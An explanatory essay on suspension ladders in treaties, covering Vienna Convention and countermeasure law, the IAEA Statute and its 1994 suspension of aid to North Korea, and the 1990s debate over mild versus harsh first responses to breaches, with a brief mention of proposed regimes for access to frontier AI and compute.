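# Graduated suspension of treaty benefits: consultation, partial cuts and restoration, from nuclear aid to AI access

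## What a suspension ladder is and the treaty law behind it

Many international agreements give a state benefits such as technical aid, tariff cuts, money or technology, on condition that it keeps certain commitments. Some also specify what happens to those benefits if the state breaks a commitment. A suspension ladder is a set order of responses to a breach, from notice and consultation through partial cuts to full withdrawal, with a way to restore the benefits. Since the 1950s, drafters have put ladders, or pieces of them, into agreements on nuclear assistance, development aid and trade. More recently, writers on AI have proposed similar arrangements for access to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and to compute (the computing power that trains and runs them).

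Suppose one state supplies another with reactor fuel, training for engineers and isotopes for hospitals, and in return the recipient admits inspectors. The recipient then shuts the inspectors out of one site. Each step of the suspension ladder is a rung, and the finding or event that allows a move to a rung is its trigger. Here the trigger might be a report from the inspectors that they have had no access for thirty days. A consultation phase follows, with perhaps sixty days of required talks before any cut. If the talks fail, the supplier may stop the training but must keep shipping fuel. This is a partial suspension, in which some benefits are stopped or reduced while the agreement and the other benefits continue. The isotopes are exempt benefits, which continue at every rung. Medical, food, safety and humanitarian supplies are usually exempt. An urgency exception lets the supplier act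 before any talks when a breach is especially grave, for instance if fuel goes missing. Restoration criteria set out what the recipient must do to get the training back, perhaps readmit the inspectors and pass two inspections.

How much a cut can achieve depends on whether the benefit is continuing or already delivered. Fuel is a continuing benefit because the supplier has to keep providing it, so suspension stops the next shipment. The reactor is a delivered benefit, and suspension does not affect it unless the agreement also gives the supplier a right to take equipment back.

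Termination, unlike suspension, ends the agreement, so the parties would have to renegotiate to restore it. Snapback reimposes a whole set of sanctions at once, as happened with the United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025. It is quick and the threat is large, but it provides no smaller penalty for a modest breach.

### Suspension under the Vienna Convention

When an agreement has no suspension ladder, the general law of treaties applies. Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has just under 120 parties. Britain's foreign ministry, now the FCDO (1980), published the full text in its treaty series that year.

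Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty only on a ground found in the treaty itself or in the Convention. Under Article 44, it must normally suspend the whole treaty or none of it. Partial suspension therefore needs a special basis, such as Article 60. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, that article allows the other to terminate the treaty or suspend it "in whole or in part".

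A breach is material if it amounts to an unlawful repudiation of the treaty, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. In 1967, when the provision was still draft article 57, Ceylon objected in the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that it would often be hard to tell whether a breach was material, according to the record compiled by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). The invented case supports this objection. Shutting inspectors out of the whole country surely defeats the purpose of the agreement. Refusing a visa to one inspector probably does not, in which case Article 60 gives the supplier no right to suspend anything, however small the cut. Article 60 therefore has no equivalent of a ladder's lower rungs, which exist for such breaches.

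The rule is harder to use when a treaty has more than two parties. The other parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend the treaty in whole or in part towards the defaulting state, or terminate it, so a single party that sides with the defaulter can block either step. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulter without the others' consent. Any other party may suspend its own performance only if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each party disarms only because the others do.

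Article 60 also bars a state from responding to a breach by suspending provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, above all bans on reprisals against protected people. Delegates added this exemption at the Vienna conference by 88 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. A nuclear supply agreement is hardly a treaty of a humanitarian character, so the hospital isotopes would have at best a weak claim to protection under it. Parties that want to spare the isotopes would be safer saying so in the agreement.

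Articles 65 to 68 of the FCDO text set out the procedure. The supplier must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency", a phrase the Convention doesn't define. If no party objects in that time, the supplier may carry out the measure. It may also withdraw the notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

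The accused state is one of the parties that can object, and it nearly always has reason to. After an objection, both sides must seek a solution through the peaceful means listed in the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If twelve months pass without a solution, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, in which a panel proposes a settlement but cannot impose one. (Only disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart, can go to the International Court of Justice by this route.) A recipient that objects on the last day of a three-month notice can delay even the start of conciliation until fifteen months after the notice. No express rule covers what happens to the fuel in the meantime.

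Waiting to respond to a breach carries a risk, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts loses the right to invoke the breach if it agrees that the treaty continues or if its conduct amounts to acquiescence. A supplier that keeps shipping fuel during talks has probably not acquiesced, particularly if it protests as it ships, but the recipient can argue that it has. A written consultation phase removes that argument because the agreement then requires the supplier to keep shipping during the talks.

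Article 72 releases the parties from performing the treaty towards each other while a suspension lasts. Their legal relations otherwise stay the same, and both sides must refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. A supplier that stopped fuel shipments and then dismantled the only plant able to make that fuel would find it hard to defend the dismantling. Termination, under Article 70, ends all duty of future performance but does not affect the rights and legal situations that performance has already created. Neither article contains criteria for restoration, and the Convention has no rule on when a party must resume performance.

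A treaty also does not lapse just because both sides have stopped keeping it. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own. In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that both states had failed to comply with the treaty, but that it would remain in force until both agreed to end it.

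### Countermeasures

A state that cannot wait for the Vienna procedure, or whose complaint falls short of a material breach, may turn to the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on the subject. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. They cover countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are excused because they respond to another state's wrongful act.

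Countermeasures differ from suspension under Article 60, which puts the obligation itself on hold. A state that takes a countermeasure is still bound by the obligation, and its failure to perform is excused only while the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 are met.

Before acting, the injured state must call on the other to comply. It must then give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may send the demand and the notice together. Article 52 makes an exception for urgent measures needed to preserve the injured state's rights. The commission had in mind a wrongdoer that empties its bank accounts before anyone can freeze them. This exception depends on how quickly the state must act, whereas the urgency exceptions in suspension ladders usually depend on how grave the breach is.

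A countermeasure must aim to induce compliance, not to punish, and this purpose limits its duration and form. It is temporary, must as far as possible allow performance to resume, and must stop as soon as the other state has ended the breach and made reparation for it. The commission took the resumption requirement from Article 72 of the Vienna Convention but did not make it absolute, because some effects cannot be undone. A state that has several lawful and effective measures available should choose one it can reverse. Countermeasures must also stop if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court with power to bind both sides, unless the wrongdoer is obstructing the case.

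Countermeasures may not affect the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals or other peremptory norms. A state taking countermeasures must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and follow any procedure for settling the dispute. If a state could suspend the clause that sends disputes to a court, nobody could test whether the suspension was lawful. Drafters of a suspension ladder have the same reason to keep the consultation body working at every rung.

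Article 51 adds that a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The standard example comes from aviation. Under a 1946 agreement and a 1960 exchange of notes, France allowed American airlines to fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. According to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), Pan American announced in 1978 that its passengers would change to a smaller aircraft in London, and France objected that the agreement ruled this out.

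Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*, a brief for law students, gives the order of events. Pan American tried to fly the route on 1 and 2 May. On the second attempt, French police sent the aircraft back to London without letting anyone off. On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, with the flights to continue meanwhile. In the interim, it introduced rules requiring French airlines to get approval for their routes to the United States and ordered a halt to Air France's service to Los Angeles.

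In December 1978 the tribunal held that the American measures were not clearly disproportionate, even though halting a whole service looks heavier than refusing to let passengers change planes. The majority weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had built its aviation policy on similar agreements with many other countries. It admitted that its assessment was approximate and that neither side had supplied evidence to settle the matter. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, accepted the legal test but had serious doubts that the United States had passed it. In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river failed the test because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Proportionality can therefore rule out an extreme response after the event, but it gives a government little help in choosing between a cut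 of 10 per cent and one of 40 per cent.

Another difficulty arises when a commitment protects everyone and a breach injures no particular state, as with many safety and human rights commitments. The commission found little state practice on countermeasures by uninjured states and considered the law uncertain, and it left the question open in Article 54.

### Benefits owed and favours

All these conditions apply only to a benefit that the supplier is legally bound to provide. A state needs no legal ground to stop a voluntary benefit. International lawyers call such a step retorsion, which a draft of the commission's commentary held by the United Nations defines as "unfriendly" conduct that breaks no international obligation of the state engaging in it. Its examples include limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid programmes. Whether a state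 ends voluntary aid in response to a breach or out of irritation, it does not have to give notice, show proportionality or resume the aid later.

How easily a supplier can stop a shipment therefore depends on the legal commitment behind it. If the supplier in the invented case sends fuel year by year as a matter of policy, it can stop tomorrow. If it has promised twenty years of fuel by treaty, it needs a legal ground for stopping, under the treaty itself, Article 60 or the law of countermeasures. Recipients want that promise because a benefit the supplier may end at will is too little in exchange for a lasting commitment, but the supplier gives up some freedom by making it. A suspension ladder is one compromise, in which the benefit becomes an obligation and the supplier keeps a defined right to interrupt it.

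### Why drafters write their own ladder

The default rules set out no graduated steps, and governments that had to rely on them have tended to suspend everything at once and find the legal argument afterwards. In December 1982 the military government of Suriname cracked down on its opponents, and the Netherlands suspended its development aid treaty with Suriname. The treaty had no suspension clause. The Dutch government argued that the human rights violations were a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground that the Vienna Convention limits to unforeseen changes that radically transform the parties' remaining obligations. The European Community used the same argument in 1991, when it suspended its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia immediately, although the agreement allowed only for denunciation on six months' notice. In 1998 Britain first meant to give Yugoslavia the twelve months'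 notice that their aviation agreement required. It then stopped the flights immediately, arguing that President Milošević's government had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record. Yugoslavia called the flight bans unlawful.

The motives were serious in each case, but none of these agreements provided a lawful step between continuing and breaking off.

The default rules also don't appoint anyone to decide whether a breach has occurred, so each state judges for itself. Under the commission's articles, if a state misjudges the facts or the law, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act. In trade law, by contrast, a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not suspend trade concessions over a breach of WTO rules until the organization's dispute settlement body authorises it, and arbitrators can fix the amount. *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation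 in Boeing dispute, says WTO* (Raja, 2020) reports that in October 2020 three arbitrators set the ceiling for European Union countermeasures over American subsidies to Boeing at $3,993,212,564 a year. The arbitrators in the 1978 case had acknowledged that their assessment was approximate.

Both sets of default rules give way to what the parties agree. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention leaves a treaty's own provisions on breach intact, and Article 55 of the commission's articles gives precedence to special rules. Drafters have used this freedom in different ways. Article XII of the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets the agency curtail or suspend its assistance, while Article 96 of the European Union's Cotonou Agreement puts consultations before "appropriate measures", its term for a proportional response if the talks fail.

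However, a special rule does not automatically displace the general one. The commission treated this as a matter of interpretation. The special rule displaces the general one only if the two actually conflict or the parties have shown that they meant the special rule to be exclusive. If an agreement has a carefully drafted ladder but doesn't say whether it is exclusive, a supplier could declare a material breach or announce countermeasures during the consultation phase, then argue that the ladder was only one option. WTO members closed that gap when they committed to seek redress for breaches only through WTO procedure.

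## 1956 to 1994: the IAEA Statute and the suspension of aid to North Korea

Article XII of the IAEA Statute is among the oldest of these special rules. Seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. It charged the new Agency with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. The power to suspend aid under Article XII links these two functions.

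Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, expected in *Atoms for Peace* that members would need that aid to very different degrees. They thought that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, which already produced fissionable material, would probably never ask the Agency for anything. A middle group, such as France with its uranium or Sweden with its technical skills, would both give and receive, and most members would mainly receive. Withholding aid as a penalty can therefore do little to the first group. The negotiators also gave most of the authority to the Board of Governors, an executive body on which the main suppliers were sure to sit, because those few states would contribute most of the material.

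### Article XII step by step

Article XII of the IAEA Statute applies to the Agency's own projects and to other arrangements whose parties ask for its safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under paragraph C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith". The Board must also report the matter to all Agency members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

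If the state does not then take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may curtail or suspend assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both. This power covers aid from other member states as well as from the Agency. The decision requires only a simple majority of the members present and voting.

A state that has broken its undertakings is reported to the Security Council before it loses any aid, so the whole UN knows of the breach while the "reasonable time" runs. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat write in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that the report matters because it alerts every country that it may need to react. Beyond the report, the formal sanctions are few and all nuclear in nature.

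A shorter provision, Article XII.A.7, overlaps with paragraph C. It gives the Agency the right to "suspend or terminate assistance and withdraw any materials and equipment" if a state does not take the requested corrective steps within a reasonable time. Only this provision mentions termination or the withdrawal of equipment. Withdrawal sounds stronger than a call for return, but the difference is small in practice because the Agency cannot collect a reactor, or most other delivered benefits, from a state that refuses to hand them over.

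Article XIX.B contains the Statute's most severe penalty. If a member state has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it, the General Conference may suspend the state's privileges and rights of membership. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, with one vote per member. The conference meets once a year unless the Board or a majority of members asks for a special session.

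These articles lack much of what makes up a suspension ladder. They do not define how long a reasonable time is. The word "curtailment" permits a partial suspension, but no scale ties the size of a cut to the gravity of the breach. No benefits are exempt, and the Board cannot cut aid before the reasonable time has passed, even in an urgent case. The drafters were more exact about unpaid contributions. Under Article XIX.A, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal two years' dues, unless the conference accepts that the cause was beyond its control.

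Article III.C of the Statute forbids the Agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance that are incompatible with the Statute, so the Board could not properly withhold a project over an unrelated dispute.

The Statute also has no criteria for restoring aid, so a suspended state has to seek restoration itself. The General Conference suspended technical aid to Israel in 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. According to an IAEA record of the conference's 1994 session, "Restoration of technical assistance to Israel" was on the agenda at Israel's request.

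### A wider trigger for the same penalty

The 1956 procedure assumed that a state would misuse something the Agency had helped it to get. But the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The Agency drew up a model agreement for these safeguards in the early 1970s. Under it, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the Board may make the reports provided for in Article XII.C and, "where applicable", take the article's other measures. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, which amounts to a consultation phase of no fixed length.

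The Board can therefore act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion, without proving that a state is building a bomb. The model agreement also excludes the Board's finding, and any measures based on it, from arbitration. But although the grounds for acting had broadened, the penalty remained the loss of nuclear aid. A state that builds its own reactors and takes little from the Agency has almost nothing to lose under Article XII, even if it commits a very serious breach.

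### The Euratom scale

Six West European states signed the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in March 1957, within five months of the IAEA Statute. Article 83 has a more finely graded list of sanctions for breaches of Euratom's safeguards rules. From mildest to most severe, they are a warning, the withdrawal of special benefits such as financial or technical assistance, outside administration of the offender for up to four months, and the total or partial withdrawal of its nuclear materials.

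Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty includes a sanction milder than any loss of benefits, and it sets a time limit on one of the harsher ones. An appeal to the Court of Justice suspends the sanction unless the court orders immediate enforcement, whereas a state that disputes a decision of the IAEA Board has no comparable way to halt it. However, Euratom's sanctions apply to companies and other operators, which are subject to courts and cannot withdraw from the treaty, while those in Article XII of the IAEA Statute apply to governments, which can leave the Agency.

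### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in December 1985. The NPT gave it eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The following month North Korea declared its nuclear material. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of the plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

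The Agency's analyses indicated several operations, and therefore more plutonium, though nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images then showed two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste, partly hidden by newly planted trees. Samples of any waste inside might have settled the question. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military.

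In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, demanded a special inspection of the two sites, and on 25 February the Board backed him. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council. The Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

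From then on North Korea claimed a unique status, under which it would admit inspectors only to preserve the "continuity of safeguards". In practice they could service cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), a report to the General Conference, records that by December 1993 the remaining safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance. In February 1994 the IAEA and North Korea agreed on a detailed list of inspection activities. When inspectors arrived in March, North Korea blocked some of these activities at its reprocessing plant, where plutonium is separated from used fuel.

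The decisive breach concerned a small reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea said the reactor still held its first load of fuel. The Agency could test that claim only if its inspectors selected and secured particular rods as they were removed, a procedure it had explained as early as February 1993. On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the Agency that it had already begun unloading the reactor. Officials from both sides held talks from 25 to 27 May while the unloading continued, and the Agency concluded that within days it would be too late to secure the rods. On 30 May the UN Security Council called for "immediate consultations" (*3383rd meeting*, 1994). The Agency offered three ways to preserve the evidence and rejected a North Korean alternative as unworkable.

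In early June Blix reported that the opportunity had gone and that the damage was irreversible. North Korea's ambassador to the UN circulated a letter in which the head of the country's atomic energy department disputed this and accused Blix of a "hasty conclusion" (Pak 1994).

On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended the Agency's non-medical assistance to North Korea, citing Article XII.C. This was 435 days after it first found the country in non-compliance. The General Conference's resolution on the dispute, adopted that September, lists five earlier Board resolutions, none of which had affected the aid.

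Article XII.C did not oblige the Board to wait that long. A reasonable time had arguably passed by the autumn of 1993, and the Board could have used the aid as pressure by threatening to cut it in April 1994, when North Korea announced that it would refuel the reactor. The Board acted only after North Korea had removed the rods. North Korea could still have opened the two waste sites, but no concession could recover the lost evidence, so the cut worked mainly as a penalty and a signal.

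The resolution was almost certain to pass because its sponsors made up a majority of the full Board. The Moscow Times' *IAEA Set to Penalize North Korea* reported that 18 of the 35 members had sponsored the draft, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Japan. Diplomats quoted by Whitaker (1994), in *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*, considered the vote significant because China, North Korea's closest ally, did not side with Pyongyang.

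The Moscow Times reported that the draft allowed medical aid, including scanning equipment, to continue. Fischer's history describes a suspension of all technical assistance, but the Agency's own report confirms that medical aid was exempt. The Statute doesn't exempt any benefits from suspension, and the Board added this exemption by resolution. The Board could still choose different exemptions in later cases, as it did in 2007, when it cut Iran's aid project by project.

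### A small benefit and an easy exit

An IAEA source told reporters that aid to North Korea's civil nuclear programme was worth about $250,000 a year, a typical sum for a developing country, and part of it was medical. The other measures in Article XII.C offered little more leverage. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor decades earlier but never delivered the power reactors that North Korea hoped for, and North Korea built its newer plants itself. The Board therefore had no large foreign supply to interrupt, and as far as the Agency's account shows, it did not call for anything to be returned.

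North Korea withdrew from the Agency three days later, on 13 June. It gave notice the same day in a diplomatic note to the United States, which keeps the official records of the Statute. In the note, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), North Korea blamed the Agency's Secretariat, which it accused of using the Board's authority to impose "sanctions". Under Article XVIII.D, any member could withdraw by written notice once the Statute had been in force for five years, and the article sets no waiting period.

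The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. When North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, the United States therefore had until June to talk it out of leaving, and succeeded one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When North Korea left the Agency in June 1994, the Agency had no advance notice, and the Director General learned of the withdrawal two days after it had taken effect.

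North Korea more likely left the Agency because it expected UN sanctions to follow than because it had so little aid to lose. The small amount of aid explains why the cut was unlikely to change North Korea's behaviour, but not why it reacted so strongly. Its foreign ministry described the Agency's decision as "a prelude" to UN sanctions, as reported by Whitaker (1994), in *N Korea 'rushing to make bomb'*. The expectation was reasonable, since Washington was already seeking an embargo and on 16 June proposed a series of increasingly severe sanctions to the Security Council. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. A state that expects penalties to escalate whatever it does will respond to the first penalty as if it were the most severe.

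The cut also left North Korea with less to lose by withdrawing. Before 10 June it would have forfeited all of the Agency's aid, but afterwards it forfeited only the medical aid, its vote and whatever chance it saw of regaining the rest. Clear criteria for restoring the aid would have given it more reason to stay, although probably not much more, given the sums involved. The highest membership sanction in Article XIX was also no longer effective, because a state that has left the Agency cannot be suspended from the privileges of membership.

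Sigal and Fischer judge the episode differently. In *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Sigal counts it as a failure of a "crime-and-punishment" strategy that nearly led the United States into war. Fischer credits the Board with prompt and decisive action, though he concedes that the special inspection had proved a very confrontational procedure. He is more critical of the Security Council, which was reluctant to follow up the breaches reported to it. Both judgements can be right, because the Board controlled very little that North Korea wanted.

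The United States had more to offer than the Agency. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in mid-June, talks led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply heavy fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The reactors alone would cost an estimated $4 billion, about 16,000 times the yearly value of the Agency's aid. The agreement also staged the benefits, with the key nuclear components to arrive only after North Korea had come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement. It did not mention North Korea rejoining the IAEA.

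### Which obligations survived

North Korea's withdrawal from the Agency released it from fewer obligations than its foreign ministry claimed. Under Article XVIII.E of the Statute, withdrawal does not affect a state's obligations under existing project agreements or its dues for the current year. North Korea's safeguards agreement, which mattered more, did not depend on membership. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that such agreements remain in force for as long as the state is party to the NPT. The Agency therefore held that North Korea still had to accept full inspections.

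North Korea answered that its suspended withdrawal from the NPT put it in a special position, and that it no longer had to let inspectors do their work. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1994), it described the suspension as a provisional, unilateral step, taken on the assumption that its talks with the United States would continue on an equal footing.

After June 1994, inspectors' access in North Korea did not closely match either legal position. The foreign ministry had declared on 13 June that they would "have nothing to do any further" in the country, but after Carter's visit North Korea let them stay at Yongbyon. In July the Agency asked to inspect four facilities and did not get into two of them. North Korean officials read its inspectors a note that gave the withdrawal as one reason why the list agreed in February no longer applied. On 5 September they offered wider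 access, citing progress in the talks with Washington, and a week later they made a visit to a new part of the reprocessing plant conditional on the next round of talks. The Agency had insisted that it could not accept a link between inspections and North Korea's talks with another government, but it had no aid left to cut and no practical way to stop North Korea from linking the two.

North Korea never fully met the obligation that formally remained in force. The Agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea up to November 2001 without progress on the main issues, and it never verified the 1992 declaration. However, it kept inspectors at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which lasted eight years.

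The freeze ended after another suspension. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The consortium responded by suspending fuel oil deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea said it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped, and within two weeks it was cutting the Agency's seals. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and declared itself outside the NPT from 11 January 2003.

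The oil was a far larger benefit than the Agency's aid, and North Korea again responded to a cut by leaving. A larger benefit may bring a longer period of restraint, but it does not guarantee that the recipient will stay and negotiate when the supplier interrupts it. The enrichment reports also suggest that North Korea's restraint was only partial. The second exit threatened the safeguards obligations that had survived the first, because the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership of the NPT. The treaty's parties issued no agreed statement on whether North Korea had left, and the Agency, which is not a party, considered itself unable to decide.

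## The 1990s dispute over whether the first response to a breach should be mild

Sigal and Fischer's opposite lessons from North Korea were part of a wider argument in the 1990s among political scientists and lawyers about how an agreement should treat a first breach. Those who favoured a mild first response thought that most offenders were confused, lacked the means to comply or were briefly tempted, and that a harsh penalty would turn them into opponents. Their critics replied that this was true mainly of agreements that required little. Under demanding agreements, they thought, states would cheat unless they lost more by cheating than they gained.

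### Small fines in villages

Much of the evidence for mild first penalties comes from communities far smaller than states. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied groups that had shared a resource for generations, including farmers on Spanish irrigation canals and villagers with common land in the Swiss and Japanese mountains. Each user of such a resource gains by taking too much, and everyone bears the loss. The users handled daily enforcement themselves. They watched each other or appointed guards who answered to them, and they punished offenders with "graduated sanctions", which depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. The first penalties were surprisingly low, although the scale could end in banishment.

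Ostrom argues that people keep such rules as long as they believe most others do. When a guard catches someone, the infraction stops, the offender's reputation suffers, and everybody learns that cheats get caught. A neighbour who breaks a rule in a bad year may need only a reminder, and a large fine could leave him resentful and less willing to comply. Someone who breaks the rules repeatedly is more dangerous because others may start to do the same, so the users raise the penalty.

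Game theorists had often assumed a much harsher response, in which one breach leads everyone to retaliate at once and forever. Ostrom found nothing like it in the field. During the 1930s depression, almost all the villagers of Yamanaka in Japan broke the rules of their commons, sneaking out at night to cut trees above the permitted size. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary and the damage limited, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, during a severe drought, a farmer who broke a dike to steal water could ruin others. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended. The villagers' tolerance thus depended on how much harm a single breach could do.

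### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed for government regulators, recommends a similarly mild first response for a different reason. A regulator seldom knows why a company has broken a rule. Some managers care only about profit, some want to do the right thing, and many have both motives at different times. Calculating managers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But opening with prosecution insults the conscientious ones, encourages the whole industry to resist, and diverts money from inspections to lawyers.

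The regulator should therefore begin with persuasion and climb an "enforcement pyramid" only if the company does not respond. The steps after persuasion are typically a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. Once the company complies, the regulator goes back to cooperating with it.

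Persuasion works partly because severe penalties can follow if it fails. Chester Bowles, who had worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. Intermediate penalties matter too, because a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it over a minor breach, and the station knows that. Snapback has the same weakness. A series of escalating penalties may deter small breaches better than a single drastic one, even though the drastic one looks tougher.

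Supporters of the theory also appealed to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of repeated games, a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, did well. However, tit-for-tat punishes the first defection immediately, with the only penalty it has. Its success supports cooperating at the start and restoring cooperation quickly, but not a first response that carries no penalty.

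The theory also has exceptions. A company that never expects to deal with the regulator again has no reason to respond to persuasion, and an operator too angry to weigh costs will not respond to fines. In such cases the regulator needs a way to stop the activity itself.

### Are most breaches deliberate?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued for patience with states because governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they argued, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the economic changes the treaty requires are still under way when compliance is measured. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires members to report how much of these chemicals they consume each year. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully met this reporting requirement. A group of experts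 found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Suspending technical aid over such a breach would take away the help these countries needed to comply.

This view became known as the management school. Its remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes also described how persistent questioning can distinguish a deliberate breach from other breaches. The accused state has to give reasons for its conduct, the other parties examine each one, and eventually the state must either comply or openly defy the treaty. A consultation phase can do this before anyone loses a benefit. Chayes and Chayes played down sanctions "except in egregious cases", so even their approach needs stronger penalties for those cases.

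Their main example of a deliberate breach was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The United States complained for years and linked the radar to progress on further arms agreements, but it kept the treaty in force throughout. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Patience worked here, although the linkage meant that refusal would put further agreements at risk. Some observers believed the United States had contributed to the problem by not reacting when the Soviet Union placed other radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its borders. A mild response then might have been less trouble than the years of argument that followed.

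Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that no statistic could settle whether states generally comply, and they treated compliance as a working assumption. But they cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who had surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

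Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that such figures mislead because states choose which treaties to sign. They imagined a school board member who counts the wrong notes at school concerts. Orchestras whose rehearsals were cut make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras now play easier music. Similarly, states that are unwilling to punish cheating may sign only treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues called the size of that change a treaty's "depth of cooperation". They argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, a position known as the enforcement school.

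Critics of a mild first response found support in arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the superpowers froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence of how states would treat a demanding agreement. The major powers repeatedly broke the more ambitious naval treaty they concluded in Washington in the early 1920s. Neither confusion nor poverty explains why two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, or why one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced.

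In trade, deeper commitments and stronger enforcement arrived together. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. The WTO authorises retaliation unless the offender withdraws the practice or pays compensation, or WTO members unanimously reject the retaliation. Downs and colleagues believed states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change. The timing fits their argument but does not prove it, since governments that had already become keener on free trade might have wanted both. Downs and colleagues also conceded that some treaties around the end of the Cold War made large arms cuts without providing for enforcement, but they questioned how deep those cuts really were, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing.

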